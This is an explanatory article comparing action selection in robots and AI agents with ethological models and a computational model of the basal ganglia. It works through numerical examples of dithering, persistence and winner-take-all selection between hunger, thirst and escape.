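# Action selection in robots and AI agents compared with the basal ganglia

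## What an action selector has to do

Action selection is the problem of deciding which of several competing behaviors an agent carries out at a given moment, or, as Seth and Bryson (2009) put it in *Natural action selection, modeling*, "what to do next". Animals, robots and software agents all face it whenever they have more possible actions than they can carry out at once. In vertebrates, the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain, may do much of this selection. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, proposed that these nuclei act as a central switch between competing systems, and many modellers have since taken up the idea. Their proposal is a convenient standard for judging the selectors that engineers build, as long as nobody assumes that evolution found the best design.

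Redgrave and colleagues start from an imaginary animal with three behaviors: feeding, drinking and escape. Each behavior has its own controller, a semi-independent module that can produce it without help from the others. If the feeding controller has the use of the body, it can find food, walk to it and eat it. However, the controllers share one mouth and one set of legs. Controllers that use different parts of the body need not compete; Redgrave and colleagues give the example of walking while chewing gum. But if a predator is standing next to the food, the animal cannot approach the food and escape the predator at the same time.

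The same kind of conflict occurs at more detailed levels. At the broadest level, an animal chooses between activities such as feeding, drinking and escape. If it chooses to feed, it must still choose which food to approach, and then which muscles to use. What counts as one "action" therefore depends on the level of description, and Seth and Bryson treat defining an action as half of the problem.

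An arbiter is a component that only chooses among controllers or weights their outputs. It usually compares them by salience, a single number for how strongly current needs and stimuli support a controller's action. The salience of feeding, for example, rises when the stomach is empty and when food is in sight. These numbers must share a common currency, meaning a scale on which different controllers can be compared. If one controller measures hunger in grams of missing fat and another measures thirst in milliliters of missing water, comparing the two numbers doesn't show which action has more support.

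With a common currency, the arbiter can be very simple. In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024) note that such a selector needs only the options' saliences, not information about what the options are. The salience calculation must then contain all the knowledge of what matters. Doubling every thirst value, for example, would make an animal with the same arbiter drink most of the time. Real animals inherit some of the weights in this calculation and learn the rest. Prescott and colleagues add that brains may also select actions without calculating salience.

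An arbiter can use the saliences in two ways. In winner-take-all selection, the arbiter fully expresses the option with the highest salience and suppresses the others. In blending, it combines the outputs of several controllers. Suppose food lies to the left and water to the right, with hunger at 0.60 and thirst at 0.59. An arbiter that averages the two walking commands, weighted by need, sends the agent toward the food at less than 1% of full speed.

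A predator stalking two birds might blend its options by heading between them, in case one flies off. *Modelling natural action selection* (Prescott, Bryson and Seth, 2007) summarizes models that Crabbe used to look for situations where such compromises are optimal. In these simple scenarios, with goals to reach and danger areas to avoid, Crabbe found that compromises usually bring little benefit. Crabbe suggested that they may be more useful between whole behaviors, such as getting food and finding shelter, than between motor commands.

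### Hunger against thirst

This example leaves out escape for now and uses the level of each need as the salience of the matching action. Hunger starts at 0.60 and thirst at 0.59. Each step of eating or drinking lowers the need it serves by 0.02, while the other need rises by 0.01. At every step, the arbiter picks the action that serves the larger need.

| Step | Hunger before | Thirst before | Action |
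|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | eat |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | drink |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.58 | eat |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.59 | drink |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.57 | eat |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | drink |

The agent never takes two bites in a row. Each action shifts the gap between the needs by 0.03, and the gap is never wider than 0.02, so one bite always makes thirst the greater need and one sip always makes hunger the greater need again. This rapid switching between closely matched actions, in which the agent carries neither through, is called dithering.

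A second agent follows the same rule but switches only when the other need leads by at least 0.15. It eats for six steps, until hunger has fallen to 0.48 and thirst has risen to 0.65. It then drinks for eleven steps and eats for eleven more. It switches twice in 28 steps, while the first agent switched 27 times.

Whether the first agent's dithering does any harm depends on how long it takes to switch. If food and water are side by side, switching takes no time. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015) explain in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* that always serving the larger need is then provably optimal. They score a simulated animal by the sum of the squares of its two deficits, because relief of a large deficit should count for more than equal relief of a small one. Lower scores are better, and after 28 steps the dithering agent is slightly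 ahead, with 0.41 against 0.43.

If the food and water are two steps apart and both agents start at the food, the result reverses. Walking satisfies neither need, so both needs rise by 0.01 with each step. The gap between the two needs doesn't change while an agent walks, so each agent takes the same sequence of bites and sips as before, with walks in between.

| | Pick the larger | Rival must lead by 0.15 |
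|---|---|---|
| Side by side, 28 steps: switches | 27 | 2 |
| Hunger and thirst at the end | 0.46 and 0.45 | 0.37 and 0.54 |
| Two steps apart, 82 steps: switches | 27 | 6 |
| Steps spent walking | 54 | 12 |
| Hunger and thirst at the end | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.31 and 0.42 |

In each round, the ditherer's bite and sip together lower each need by 0.01, while its two walks together raise each need by 0.04. It therefore gets hungrier and thirstier every round, even though it always acts on its most pressing need. The other agent's walks also raise each need by 0.04 per round, but it takes eleven bites and eleven sips, which lower each need by 0.11.

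The walk is a switching cost, the time, energy or computation an agent loses by changing from one action or module to another. Marshall and colleagues also model this cost as travel time, during which the animal can reduce neither deficit. When they let the two motivations inhibit each other, the animal switched less often and ended up with smaller deficits at every travel time they tried.

The 0.15 margin gives the agent persistence, or hysteresis, which means that a selected action tends to stay selected after its support has fallen below a rival's. *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* (Bryson, 2008) instead uses a latch, which consists of two thresholds and one bit of memory. With thresholds of 0.60 and 0.20, for example, hunger takes control of the agent when it reaches 0.60 and keeps control until it drops to 0.20. Between the thresholds, the bit records whether hunger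 is in control. The latch depends only on the level of one drive, whereas the margin compares two. Circuits with positive feedback can produce persistence without any explicit rule.

Lock-in is persistence so strong that an action continues when the agent should drop it. One cause is a high margin. With a margin of 0.60, the agent eats for 21 steps, and thirst reaches 0.80 before the first sip. Another cause is a missing check on progress. Redgrave and colleagues hold that a selection should end when the action has succeeded or is proving ineffective, so an animal that finds no food should stop looking even if it is as hungry as ever.

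### The criteria for good selection

Redgrave and colleagues worked out in 1999 what a good selector should achieve, and Prescott and colleagues restated most of it in their robot study of 2024. Their requirements come down to five:

1. The best-supported option wins.
2. A small lead settles the contest quickly.
3. The losers do not distort the winner's action.
4. The winner persists.
5. Urgent interruptions still get through.

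The agent that creeps toward its food at under 1% of full speed selects the right action but fails on distortion, because the drinking controller's command still reaches its legs. A selector also has to choose even when one option leads only slightly, because close contests are common and a hungry, thirsty animal neither eats nor drinks while it deliberates. A deterministic rule such as "pick the larger" cannot settle an exact tie, which would leave the animal stuck like Buridan's ass, the donkey of philosophical legend that stands between food and water. Marshall and colleagues had to start their simulated animal with slightly unequal deficits to avoid this deadlock.

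Persistence is compatible with the demand that a small lead be enough, because the two apply at different times. When no action is under way, a lead of 0.01 should decide the matter outright. Once the agent is eating, a rival should need a larger lead to take over, so feeding can continue at a level of salience too low to have started it.

Persistence and interruption are harder to reconcile. Suppose the agent with the 0.15 margin has just taken its third bite, with hunger at 0.54 and thirst at 0.62, when a hawk appears in the distance and escape gets a salience of 0.66. Under the "pick the larger" rule, the agent would run at once. Under the margin rule it keeps eating, because escape leads hunger by only 0.12. Two bites later hunger has fallen to 0.50, the lead is 0.16, and the agent runs. With a margin of 0.60, it would eat and drink for another 55 steps before running, not counting the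 walk to the water.

The conflict arises because the arbiter compares only saliences, so a margin that prevents a slightly stronger thirst from interrupting also prevents a slightly stronger fear from doing so. Bryson lets urgent goals bypass the latch. The agent rechecks its top-level goals on every cycle, many times a second, and a higher-priority goal, such as fleeing, takes over even while hunger is latched. Looking around for predators can have high priority and low frequency, so that it happens regularly without taking up all the agent's time.

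Redgrave and colleagues expect animals to amplify the salience of possible threats before the contest begins, but an agent tuned this way also flees from many harmless things. If the salience of every threat is multiplied by 1.5, the hawk interrupts the third bite immediately, but so does a passing shadow with a raw salience of 0.47, which is weaker than the hunger it displaces. In *Flexible Latching*, Rohlfshagen and Bryson describe the task for domestic robots as a balance between responsiveness and persistence, and no single margin maximizes both.

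### Central selection and coherent behavior

Controllers can compete in three broad ways. Under fixed priority, the designer ranks them in advance. If drinking ranks above feeding, it wins whenever it is active, however hungry the agent is. Under mutual inhibition, each controller suppresses all the others until only the most active one is left, without any arbiter. With a central switch, each controller sends its salience to an arbiter, which allows or blocks it. Redgrave and colleagues favor the switch for large systems, partly because it needs fewer connections. Mutual inhibition among n controllers takes n(n−1) connections, while a central switch takes 2n. With three controllers, such as feeding, drinking and escape, both take six. With ten, mutual inhibition takes 90 and the switch takes 20. Adding an eleventh controller takes 20 more connections under mutual inhibition but only two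 more with the switch.

People often confuse central selection, which is a property of the mechanism, with coherent behavior, in which an observer sees the agent pursue one thing long enough to get somewhere. The agent that picks the larger need has a central arbiter, but it dithers until it is worse off than when it started. Behavior can also be coherent without a central arbiter. Prescott and colleagues allowed in 2007 that an animal may "flip" from one pattern of behavior to another with no identifiable switch inside it.

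*Evolving action selection and selective attention without action, attention, or selection* describes a simulated animal whose only internal parts are direct, continuously active links from sensors to motors, shaped by a genetic algorithm. The animal still shows the full range of action selection phenomena, so a selector is not necessary in principle. But such a minimal animal is much weaker evidence that a large brain, with many widely separated controllers, could manage without one.

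Brain recordings do not easily settle the question either. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave hungry and thirsty mice repeated choices between food and water, and the mice made long runs of the same choice. About 20% of the recorded neurons carried information about the coming choice before its cue arrived, and these neurons were spread across the hypothalamus, midbrain, striatum and frontal cortex. The goal is therefore not represented in a single region. But a central switch that broadcast its decision widely could produce the same pattern, so the location of these signals does not show where the choice was made.

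## How animals switch between competing needs

Ethologists, who study animal behavior under natural conditions, had to explain switching long before anyone built a robot that could run out of power. Their early models explained why an animal becomes readier for an activity the longer it goes without it, but explained much less about what happens when an animal is ready for two activities at once.

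### Lorenz's reservoir and the drive model

Konrad Lorenz published a hydraulic model in 1950 that represents each instinctive activity as a tank of water. As Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, explains, water runs into the tank continuously, so readiness builds up over time. A valve holds the water back. The water pushes on the valve from inside, and an external stimulus, such as the sight of a rival, pulls on it from outside like a weight on a scale pan. The net force on the valve is

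force = Sp + kR − S

where R is the volume of water, k converts volume into pressure, Sp is the strength of the external stimulus and S is the restraint that higher brain centers impose. When the force is positive, the valve opens and the animal performs the activity, more intensely if the flow is strong. Performing it drains the tank, so the pressure drops.

The water and the stimulus can substitute for each other. With k at 1 and S at 0.8, a tank holding 0.5 opens only if the stimulus is above 0.3, while a tank holding 0.9 opens with no stimulus. The model therefore predicts "vacuum activity", in which an animal acts without anything to act on. Tyrrell gives the example of cats that stalk when nothing is there after a long time without prey.

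However, the model covers only one activity at a time. If the feeding and drinking tanks are full and the animal can see food and water, both valves open and it would try to eat and drink at once. A larger S could hold one valve shut, but the model has no rule for deciding which.

The drive model, associated mainly with the psychologist Clark Hull, adds the missing comparison between systems such as feeding. It combines all the stimuli relevant to each system into one number, the drive, which serves as that system's salience. The comparison is winner-take-all, so the system with the highest drive controls the body and selects a particular action, such as searching or chewing. In Hull's version, a drive is the product of learned habit strength and stimulus strength.

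When two drives are high and reflect only internal deficits, the model predicts that the animal will dither, like the agent that always serves its larger need. Tyrrell, who also tested a drive model in a simulated animal, points out that external stimuli can prevent this, because food and water attract an animal more strongly when it is close to them. Suppose the sight of food adds 0.10 to the feeding drive when the animal is beside the food and nothing when it is beside the water, and the sight of water affects the drinking drive in the same way. An animal at the food then leaves only when its thirst exceeds its hunger by more than 0.10. As it walks to the water, the attraction of the food weakens and that of the water grows, so it doesn't turn back. This helps the animal persist only when it is closer to one source than to the other.

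### Displacement activities

Niko Tinbergen's model from around the same time arranges instincts in a hierarchy. Broad instincts such as reproduction pass activation down to narrower ones such as fighting and nest building when the right external stimuli are present. Instincts on the same level suppress one another, so strong activation of one should normally keep the others from driving behavior.

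Tinbergen also described cases where an animal with two conflicting tendencies does something unrelated to either. A male stickleback attacks rivals inside his territory and flees from them outside it. At the boundary, where both tendencies are strong, he may stand on his head and dig in the sand, as if he were starting a nest. Fighting cocks sometimes break off to peck at the ground. Tinbergen called such behavior a displacement activity and proposed that the energy of the two blocked drives spills over into a third behavior.

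Van Iersel and Bol offered a different explanation in 1958, based on terns that preen when their tendencies to sit on the eggs and to flee are in balance. Each tendency alone would inhibit preening, but when the two are evenly matched, they inhibit each other and so inhibit preening less. In this explanation, called disinhibition, preening needs no energy from the other two tendencies. If so, the usual causes of preening should still affect it. Rowell found in 1961 that chaffinches in a conflict preened more when their feathers were wet or sticky, which the spillover theory gives no particular reason to expect.

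On either explanation, displacement activities are evidence that the two strongest options are competing and neither is winning. They also show that close competition doesn't always cause dithering, since a third, weaker option can take control of the animal's behavior. The evidence is indirect, though, because observers infer the two strong drives from the situation and from what the animal does before and after.

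### Time-sharing

David McFarland turned disinhibition into a general hypothesis about how animals divide their time. He and Richard Sibly described a "behavioral final common path", a shared route to the muscles that only one system can use at a time. McFarland asked what determines when one system takes over from another.

Under ordinary competition, a dove that is hungrier than it is thirsty begins to drink when its tendency to drink becomes stronger than its tendency to feed. Under time-sharing, feeding stays dominant throughout. The feeding system stops inhibiting drinking for a while and then inhibits it again, so it controls when the drinking bout starts and ends. The bird's thirst affects how vigorously it drinks in that time, but not how much time it has.

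McFarland and Lloyd tested time-sharing in 1973 with hungry and thirsty doves that pecked keys for food and water. They interrupted the birds for various lengths of time and recorded which activity came next. Birds interrupted during the dominant activity went back to it. Birds interrupted during the secondary activity resumed it after a short break, but tended to go to the dominant activity after a long one. Time-sharing predicts this result if the time allotted to the secondary activity keeps running during the break.

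Several results would count against the hypothesis:

- Making the animal thirstier, while hunger stays dominant, brings drinking forward or lengthens the drinking bouts.
- When the experimenter removes the water, the animal feeds straight through the time it would have spent drinking.
- Interruptions of the secondary activity have the same effect however long they last.

The dove experiment tested only the last of these. It also did not rule out a model that challenges time-sharing in a different way, by producing the same pattern without a dominant system that allocates time.

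Later experiments varied how hard it was to switch. Larkin and McFarland studied this in 1978, and other researchers varied the distance between resources for grasshoppers, locusts and laboratory rabbits. Marshall and colleagues, who review these experiments, report that greater distances led to longer visits and fewer switches. Bout length therefore depends on more than the animal's needs. Animals that choose between two sources of intermittent reward also switch less often when each switch takes longer. For them, waiting to switch has a separate benefit, because a reward becomes more likely at the source they have left alone.

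### Inhibition and positive feedback

Ludlow proposed in 1976 that the current activity inhibits all the others until one of them is strong enough to overcome the inhibition. That activity then takes over and inhibits the rest. For example, if the inhibition is 1.25 times the strength of the current drive, an animal that is eating with a hunger of 0.60 switches to drinking only if its thirst is above 0.75.

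With the same bites and sips as in the earlier example, this animal takes five bites, nine sips and then eight bites. A fixed margin gives bouts of constant length, but under Ludlow's rule the margin is a fraction of the current need, so the bouts slowly shorten as both needs decline.

Positive feedback strengthens the current activity instead of weakening its rivals. Wiepkema argued in 1971 that feeding works this way, with the first bites of a meal increasing the tendency to eat. Houston and Sumida built this into a model of feeding and drinking in 1985. In the notation of Marshall and colleagues, the tendency v to perform an activity is the sum of the deficit x and a feedback term f:

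v = x + f

f′ = −βx′ − αf

The prime marks denote rates of change. The feedback grows with strength β as the deficit falls, and it decays at rate α. The animal performs whichever activity has the larger v. If it eats at rate g, then x′ = −g, so the feedback from feeding changes at rate βg − αf. When the animal stops eating, this feedback decays. The model covers periods too short for a neglected deficit to grow noticeably.

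Eating one unit of food reduces the deficit by one unit and adds β units of feedback, before any leaks away. If β is less than 1, each bite lowers the tendency to eat, and the animal dithers when its two needs are closely matched. If β is greater than 1, the first bites raise the tendency to eat. The feedback then levels off near βg/α while the deficit keeps falling, so the tendency to eat eventually drops below the tendency to drink.

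The equations also give the length of the bouts when the two activities have the same parameters and switching takes no time. At each switch the two tendencies are equal, so the extra feedback for the activity that is ending must exactly offset its smaller deficit. In a regular alternation with bouts of length T, the gap between the deficits at each switch is gT/2. The gap between the feedback terms is (βg/α)tanh(αT/2), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Setting the two equal gives

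αT/2 = β tanh(αT/2)

This has a solution with T above zero only if β is greater than 1. For large β, T is close to 2β/α. If the feedback leaks away at 0.1 per second, the bouts settle at these lengths:

| Feedback strength β | Bout length |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | no lasting bouts |
| 1.2 | 16 seconds |
| 1.5 | 26 seconds |
| 2 | 38 seconds |
| 3 | 60 seconds |

The eating rate g cancels out, so an animal that eats twice as fast eats twice as much per bout but switches just as often. The effect of distance depends on β. At β = 1.2, a 30-second walk between food and water lengthens the bouts from 16 to 21 seconds, because the feedback for the old activity fades on the way. At β = 3, the walk makes almost no difference, so feedback of a fixed strength explains at most part of why animals stay longer when the alternative is farther away.

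The model also accounts for how doves behave after an interruption. For example, a bird with a food deficit of 10 and a water deficit of 8 might be drinking because drinking has 3 units of feedback and feeding has none left, which makes its tendency to drink 11 and its tendency to eat 10. After a two-second interruption, the drinking feedback has decayed to about 2.5, and the bird goes on drinking. After five seconds, the feedback has decayed to 1.8 and the tendency to drink is 9.8, so the bird eats. Houston and Sumida concluded that both their model and Ludlow's could explain the interruption data, so those data don't require time-sharing.

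The two mechanisms can also work together. Marshall and colleagues added mutual inhibition to the feedback model, which makes the equation for the first tendency

v₁′ = (1 − β)x₁′ + α(x₁ − v₁) − wv₂

where w is the strength of the inhibition. If w is greater than α, the two tendencies push each other apart, an instability that winner-take-all circuits also use. If w is smaller, they settle close together and the animal switches more. The best-performing animals in their simulations all had w greater than α. The stakes were moderate: on average, the best and worst settings differed by a little over 12% in the animal's final penalty score.

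Bout lengths do not reliably show which mechanism an animal uses. In one simulation by Marshall and colleagues, feedback alone gave regular bouts, while adding inhibition gave irregular bouts that grew longer. But the model with both feedback and inhibition can also produce bouts that get shorter. Some records of feeding and drinking in Barbary doves resemble the irregular pattern, although those experiments interrupted the birds on a different schedule.

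Bryson suggests that hormones and other chemical signals may also help animals persist with a goal. These signals last for minutes or longer, whereas electrical activity in neurons can change within tens of milliseconds, so a chemical signal could keep a goal steady while faster circuits choose the individual movements. Bryson's argument is about how such signals would be useful, and is supported by work with artificial agents rather than measurements in animals.

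### Recordings from hungry and thirsty mice

Richman and colleagues held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food. The spouts were equally far from the mouse's mouth, so distance would not favor either choice. One odor signaled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which it got. A second odor signaled no reward. The mice made hundreds of choices per session, getting a small drop each time, until they wanted neither.

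The 15 mice made long runs of one choice that ended abruptly. The lengths of the runs fitted a process with a constant switching probability of about 6% per choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. The mice did not choose at random, and they did not rank their needs, which would have meant satisfying one completely before turning to the other. Nor did they serve whichever need was larger, since that would have evened the two out and then led to regular alternation.

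Richman and colleagues measured a mouse's hunger and thirst at each moment by how much food and water it went on to take before it was full. Thirstier mice chose water more often, but a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. When the two needs were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time, and the rate generally stayed above 80% even as the opposing need grew. Choices in this task therefore followed a persistent state, which the needs biased without determining each choice.

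The recordings support this interpretation. Neural activity before the odor predicted the mouse's upcoming choice equally well whether or not the previous trial had brought a reward. The prediction became unreliable just before a switch, which should not have happened if the neurons merely reflected the last thing the mouse had tasted.

To explain the switches, Richman and colleagues modeled the brain's state as a ball on a surface with one well for food and one for water. Hunger and thirst set the depths of the wells, and eating or drinking makes the matching well shallower. Random noise moves the ball, and its position when the odor arrives determines the choice. A switch happens when noise carries the ball over the ridge between the wells. With too much noise the model switches too often, and with too little it gets stuck on one need. The researchers fitted three parameters to the choices,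 so the match in run lengths is weaker evidence than a successful advance prediction would be.

The model also predicts that mice will switch more often after a longer wait, even if their needs haven't changed, and they did. The Houston and Sumida model can explain this too, since feedback fades while the animal waits. An experiment with nothing to eat or drink is harder for it to explain. With the spouts out of reach, the researchers used light to activate thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time. On average, brain activity shifted toward the pattern that preceded water choices, and it returned only slowly after the light went off. The state persisted even though the mice couldn't drink, which suggests that persistence does not depend entirely on feedback from consumption, though only two mice were tested.

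The results also fit poorly with time-sharing. If the dominant system allots a fixed time to the other activity, bouts of that activity should have a typical length, but a constant chance of switching produces many short bouts and a few very long ones. When bursts of light induced artificial thirst in mice that were only hungry, the mice switched to water during some bursts and not others. Under strict time-sharing, hunger would determine when they switched, unless the light briefly made thirst the dominant need.

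In *INGEsT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) raise three objections to the design of Richman and colleagues' experiment: the food contained added salt, the mouse chose when an odor prompted it, and food and water were always on opposite sides, so neurons that seem to represent water might represent a direction. The last objection matters because mice often favor one side. In a task where Zhao and colleagues kept swapping the active port, one mouse made 88 unrewarded pokes on the left and only 21 on the right. Two of Richman and colleagues' findings partly answer the objections about odor and direction. Mice that moved freely between levers, with no odor to prompt them, also chose in long runs, and artificial thirst shifted brain activity even when there was no spout to turn toward. But the brain recordings came only from mice with their heads fixed.

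Zhao and colleagues built a chamber where mice could move freely between ordinary dry pellets and water. Once hungry mice knew the chamber, they ate first and drank only near the end of the session. After three sessions of training, they tended to start switching between eating and drinking about 10 to 20 minutes in. Dry food can cause thirst, so some of these switches may be responses to growing thirst rather than random departures from a persistent state.

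The brain's selector may also receive unreliable signals about need. Eiselt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Hunger or thirst state uncertainty is resolved by outcome evaluation*, found that when they varied hunger and thirst, mice sometimes made the wrong choice, such as seeking food when they were thirsty. A mouse that misreads its own state could stay with the wrong option for a while even if its selector worked perfectly. Need does, however, change how the brain responds to a cue. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, mice learned separate tones for food and water, and the response of their dopamine neurons, which signal reward, depended on which of the two the mouse lacked. The mice lacked only one at a time, so the experiment bears on how need sets a cue's salience, not on how two strong needs compete.

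Richman and colleagues built a model that switched realistically between needs without a separate component to trigger the switches. Their probes reached only a small fraction of the brain, so the brain may still have such a component.

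## The basal ganglia model of selection

The basal ganglia are the leading candidate for such a component. Diseases of these nuclei, including Parkinson's and Huntington's, disturb a wide range of movements, and stimulating neurons there can immediately evoke movement. But damage to the nuclei does not prevent movement (Humphries and Gurney, 2021, *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*). By the late 1990s, many neuroscientists had concluded that the basal ganglia help to choose between movements that other parts of the brain initiate, but they had not yet explained how.

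### From command to movement

Redgrave and colleagues use the term "command system" for any part of the brain that can specify an action, so a command system is a controller. Command systems exist at every level from the brainstem to the cortex, and they connect directly to the centers that drive the muscles. Many of these connections have a side branch that carries a copy of the command to the basal ganglia. A command, such as one to bite, therefore doesn't have to travel through the basal ganglia, which only need to permit it.

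The copies arrive at the large striatum and the much smaller subthalamic nucleus. The output comes from the internal segment of the globus pallidus and the pars reticulata of the substantia nigra. Neurons in these output nuclei fire constantly, at about 60 spikes per second in primates, and inhibit their targets in the thalamus and brainstem. This inhibition blocks every action by default. When the striatal neurons for eating become active, they inhibit the output neurons for eating. Those neurons then stop inhibiting their targets, and the animal eats. Van Iersel and Bol had used the same principle, disinhibition, to explain preening in terns.

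Two more parts complete the circuit. The external segment of the globus pallidus receives signals from both input nuclei and sends signals only to other parts of the basal ganglia. The pars compacta of the substantia nigra supplies the striatum with dopamine.

The basal ganglia need a common scale to compare commands. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the pattern of firing in a group of neurons could specify an action, while the total amount of firing could give its salience. Recordings in monkeys provide some support for this. The striatum may also screen out weak commands before they compete. Prescott, Gurney and Redgrave (2002) explain in *Basal Ganglia* that a striatal neuron can have up to 30,000 synapses but only a few from any one source, so it fires only when many inputs arrive together.

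The selection theory also assumes that each action has its own channel, a separate group of neurons in every nucleus. As evidence, *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* cites findings that the striatum's map of the arm, leg and face continues through the other nuclei, and that output neurons for the same action lie close together. These findings concern body parts and particular movements, so separate channels for whole behaviors such as feeding are more speculative.

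### The 2001 model

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I*, turned this anatomy into a circuit that selects. Each channel has one unit per nucleus, or two in the striatum, and each unit represents the average activity of many neurons. The units are leaky integrators, whose activity a moves toward their total input u at a rate set by k:

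a′ = −k(a − u)

Once the circuit has settled, a equals u, so the inputs alone determine the final result. The equations below use the weights in the source code of Nengo, a neural network simulator, where they are credited to the 2001 model. The salience of channel i is sᵢ, and f keeps each unit's output between 0 and 1.

D1ᵢ = f((1 + λ)sᵢ − 0.2)

D2ᵢ = f((1 − λ)sᵢ − 0.2)

Nᵢ = f(sᵢ − Pᵢ + 0.25)

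E = 0.9(N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ)

Pᵢ = f(E − D2ᵢ + 0.2)

Yᵢ = f(E − D1ᵢ − 0.3Pᵢ + 0.2)

D1 and D2 are two populations of striatal neurons, named after their dopamine receptors. N is the subthalamic nucleus, P is the external pallidum and Y is the output that holds an action back. The level of dopamine, λ, strengthens the salience signal in D1 neurons and weakens it in D2 neurons. The constants added to N, P and Y keep these units active when no action has any salience, so the circuit then blocks every action.

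Selection depends on the contrast between D1 and E in the last equation. D1 inhibits only the output of its own channel, while the excitation E from the subthalamic nucleus reaches the outputs of all channels equally. An action is selected if the inhibition in its channel outweighs this shared excitation. Gurney and colleagues call this circuit the selection pathway.

Without the control pathway, each additional competitor would add to the shared excitation until no action could be selected. In this pathway, the more the subthalamic nucleus excites the external pallidum, the more the pallidum inhibits the subthalamic nucleus in return, so the total excitation barely grows. The companion paper, *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. II* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 2001), calls this property capacity scaling.

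### A contest between three actions

Suppose eating has a salience of 0.7, drinking 0.4 and escape 0.2, with dopamine at the standard λ of 0.2. For eating, the striatal D1 value is 1.2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.64, and the D2 value is 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.36.

The subthalamic nucleus and the external pallidum depend on each other, so their values take some algebra. Substituting the equation for P into the one for N gives, for any active channel,

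Nᵢ = sᵢ + D2ᵢ + 0.05 − E

This is 1.11 − E for eating, 0.57 − E for drinking and 0.25 − E for escape. If the escape unit is silent, then E = 0.9(1.68 − 2E), which gives E = 0.54. Since 0.54 is more than 0.25, the escape unit is indeed silent. The remaining values follow:

| | Eat | Drink | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Striatum, D1 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Striatum, D2 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
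| Subthalamic nucleus | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0 |
| External pallidum | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Output | 0 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

With no salience in any channel, all three outputs would rest at 0.17. The eating channel's output falls from that level to zero, so the animal eats. The outputs for drinking and escape rise above 0.17, so the circuit blocks those actions more strongly than it would at rest. The eating channel provides 0.57 of the 0.60 units of subthalamic activity that suppress the other two actions.

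Recordings from rats show a similar imbalance. *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2006) cites a 1999 experiment by Gulley and others on output neurons whose firing changed during movement, in which 79% fired more and 21% fired less. Increases should outnumber decreases if the circuit suppresses the losing actions as well as removing inhibition from the chosen one, provided there are more losers than winners. If it only removed inhibition, there would be only decreases.

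If a hawk now raises the salience of escape to 0.9, the shared excitation climbs from 0.54 to 0.83. This pushes the output for eating from zero to 0.19, above its resting level, while strong D1 activity brings the output for escape down to zero, so eating stops and escape starts. These are settled values, which don't show the timing of the switch. Redgrave and colleagues add that signals through the subthalamic nucleus appear to reach the output nuclei before the striatal signals do, so the current action would pause briefly before the new one begins.

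Close contests are harder for the circuit. To measure how far it lets an action through, Prescott and colleagues in 2024 defined a gating signal

e = 1 − Y / Y at rest

which they limit to the range from 0 to 1. Eating has an e of 1 in the table, so it runs at full strength. If the salience of drinking rises from 0.4 to 0.6, however, the e of eating falls to 0.60. Drinking stays blocked, so the best-supported action still wins, but it proceeds at 60% of full strength. The circuit alone therefore doesn't fully meet the requirement that a small lead should settle the contest.

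The model handles many weaker competing actions much better. Adding nine actions with a salience of 0.4 to the original three raises the shared excitation only from 0.54 to 0.56, and eating still has an e of 0.99. Without feedback from the external pallidum, each of the nine would add 0.585 to the shared excitation. In the original example, cutting that feedback raises all three outputs to their maximum of 1, and the animal does nothing.

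Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (1998), in *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device*, had made the same cut in an early version of the model. They activated three competitors in turn, with saliences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The intact circuit selected the first, kept it selected when the second arrived, and switched to the third. After the cut, the circuit no longer fully released the winners, and the arrival of the weaker second competitor increased the inhibition on the first.

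Salience can also represent evidence for an option rather than the strength of a need. Rafal Bogacz noticed that the wiring could carry out a statistical test that chooses between options as evidence accumulates, and he developed the idea with Gurney. In Humphries and Gurney's description of this version, the inputs are pieces of evidence, and each output is the negative logarithm of the probability that its option is correct. The circuit selects an option when its output falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it would select an option once the probability that it was correct rose above about 95%, because −ln(0.95) is about 0.05. Probability is then the common currency, which makes the model relevant to perceptual decisions as well as to hunger and thirst.

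Since 2001, researchers have found at least two types of neuron in the globus pallidus, with different inputs and targets, and many more cell types in the striatum. The original model selects actions without most of this circuitry, so it does not explain what the circuitry is for. Humphries and Gurney concede that the model had flaws from the start and judge it by how useful it has been.

### Persistence through the thalamus

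These equations do not account for what the animal was just doing. If hunger and thirst are both 0.6 and escape is 0.2, eating and drinking each have an e of 0.26, regardless of which came first, so the animal would attempt both weakly.

Humphries and Gurney later embedded the circuit in a larger loop. The output nuclei inhibit the thalamus, which excites the motor cortex, which sends salience signals back to the striatum and subthalamic nucleus. When the circuit selects an action, it reduces its inhibition of that action's part of the thalamus, so the action's salience rises. The thalamic reticular nucleus, a neighboring structure, adds inhibition between channels.

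Adding 0.2 to the salience of an action already under way gives a simple illustration of the loop's effect. If the animal in the tie was already eating, eating now has a salience of 0.8 and its e rises to 0.93, while drinking stays blocked. The loop therefore helps the animal persist with an action and also helps settle close contests, which the inner circuit handles poorly. It resembles the positive feedback in Houston and Sumida's model, except that the feedback comes from the action being selected rather than from consuming food or water. Feedback from selection might keep a goal active even when there is nothing to eat or drink.

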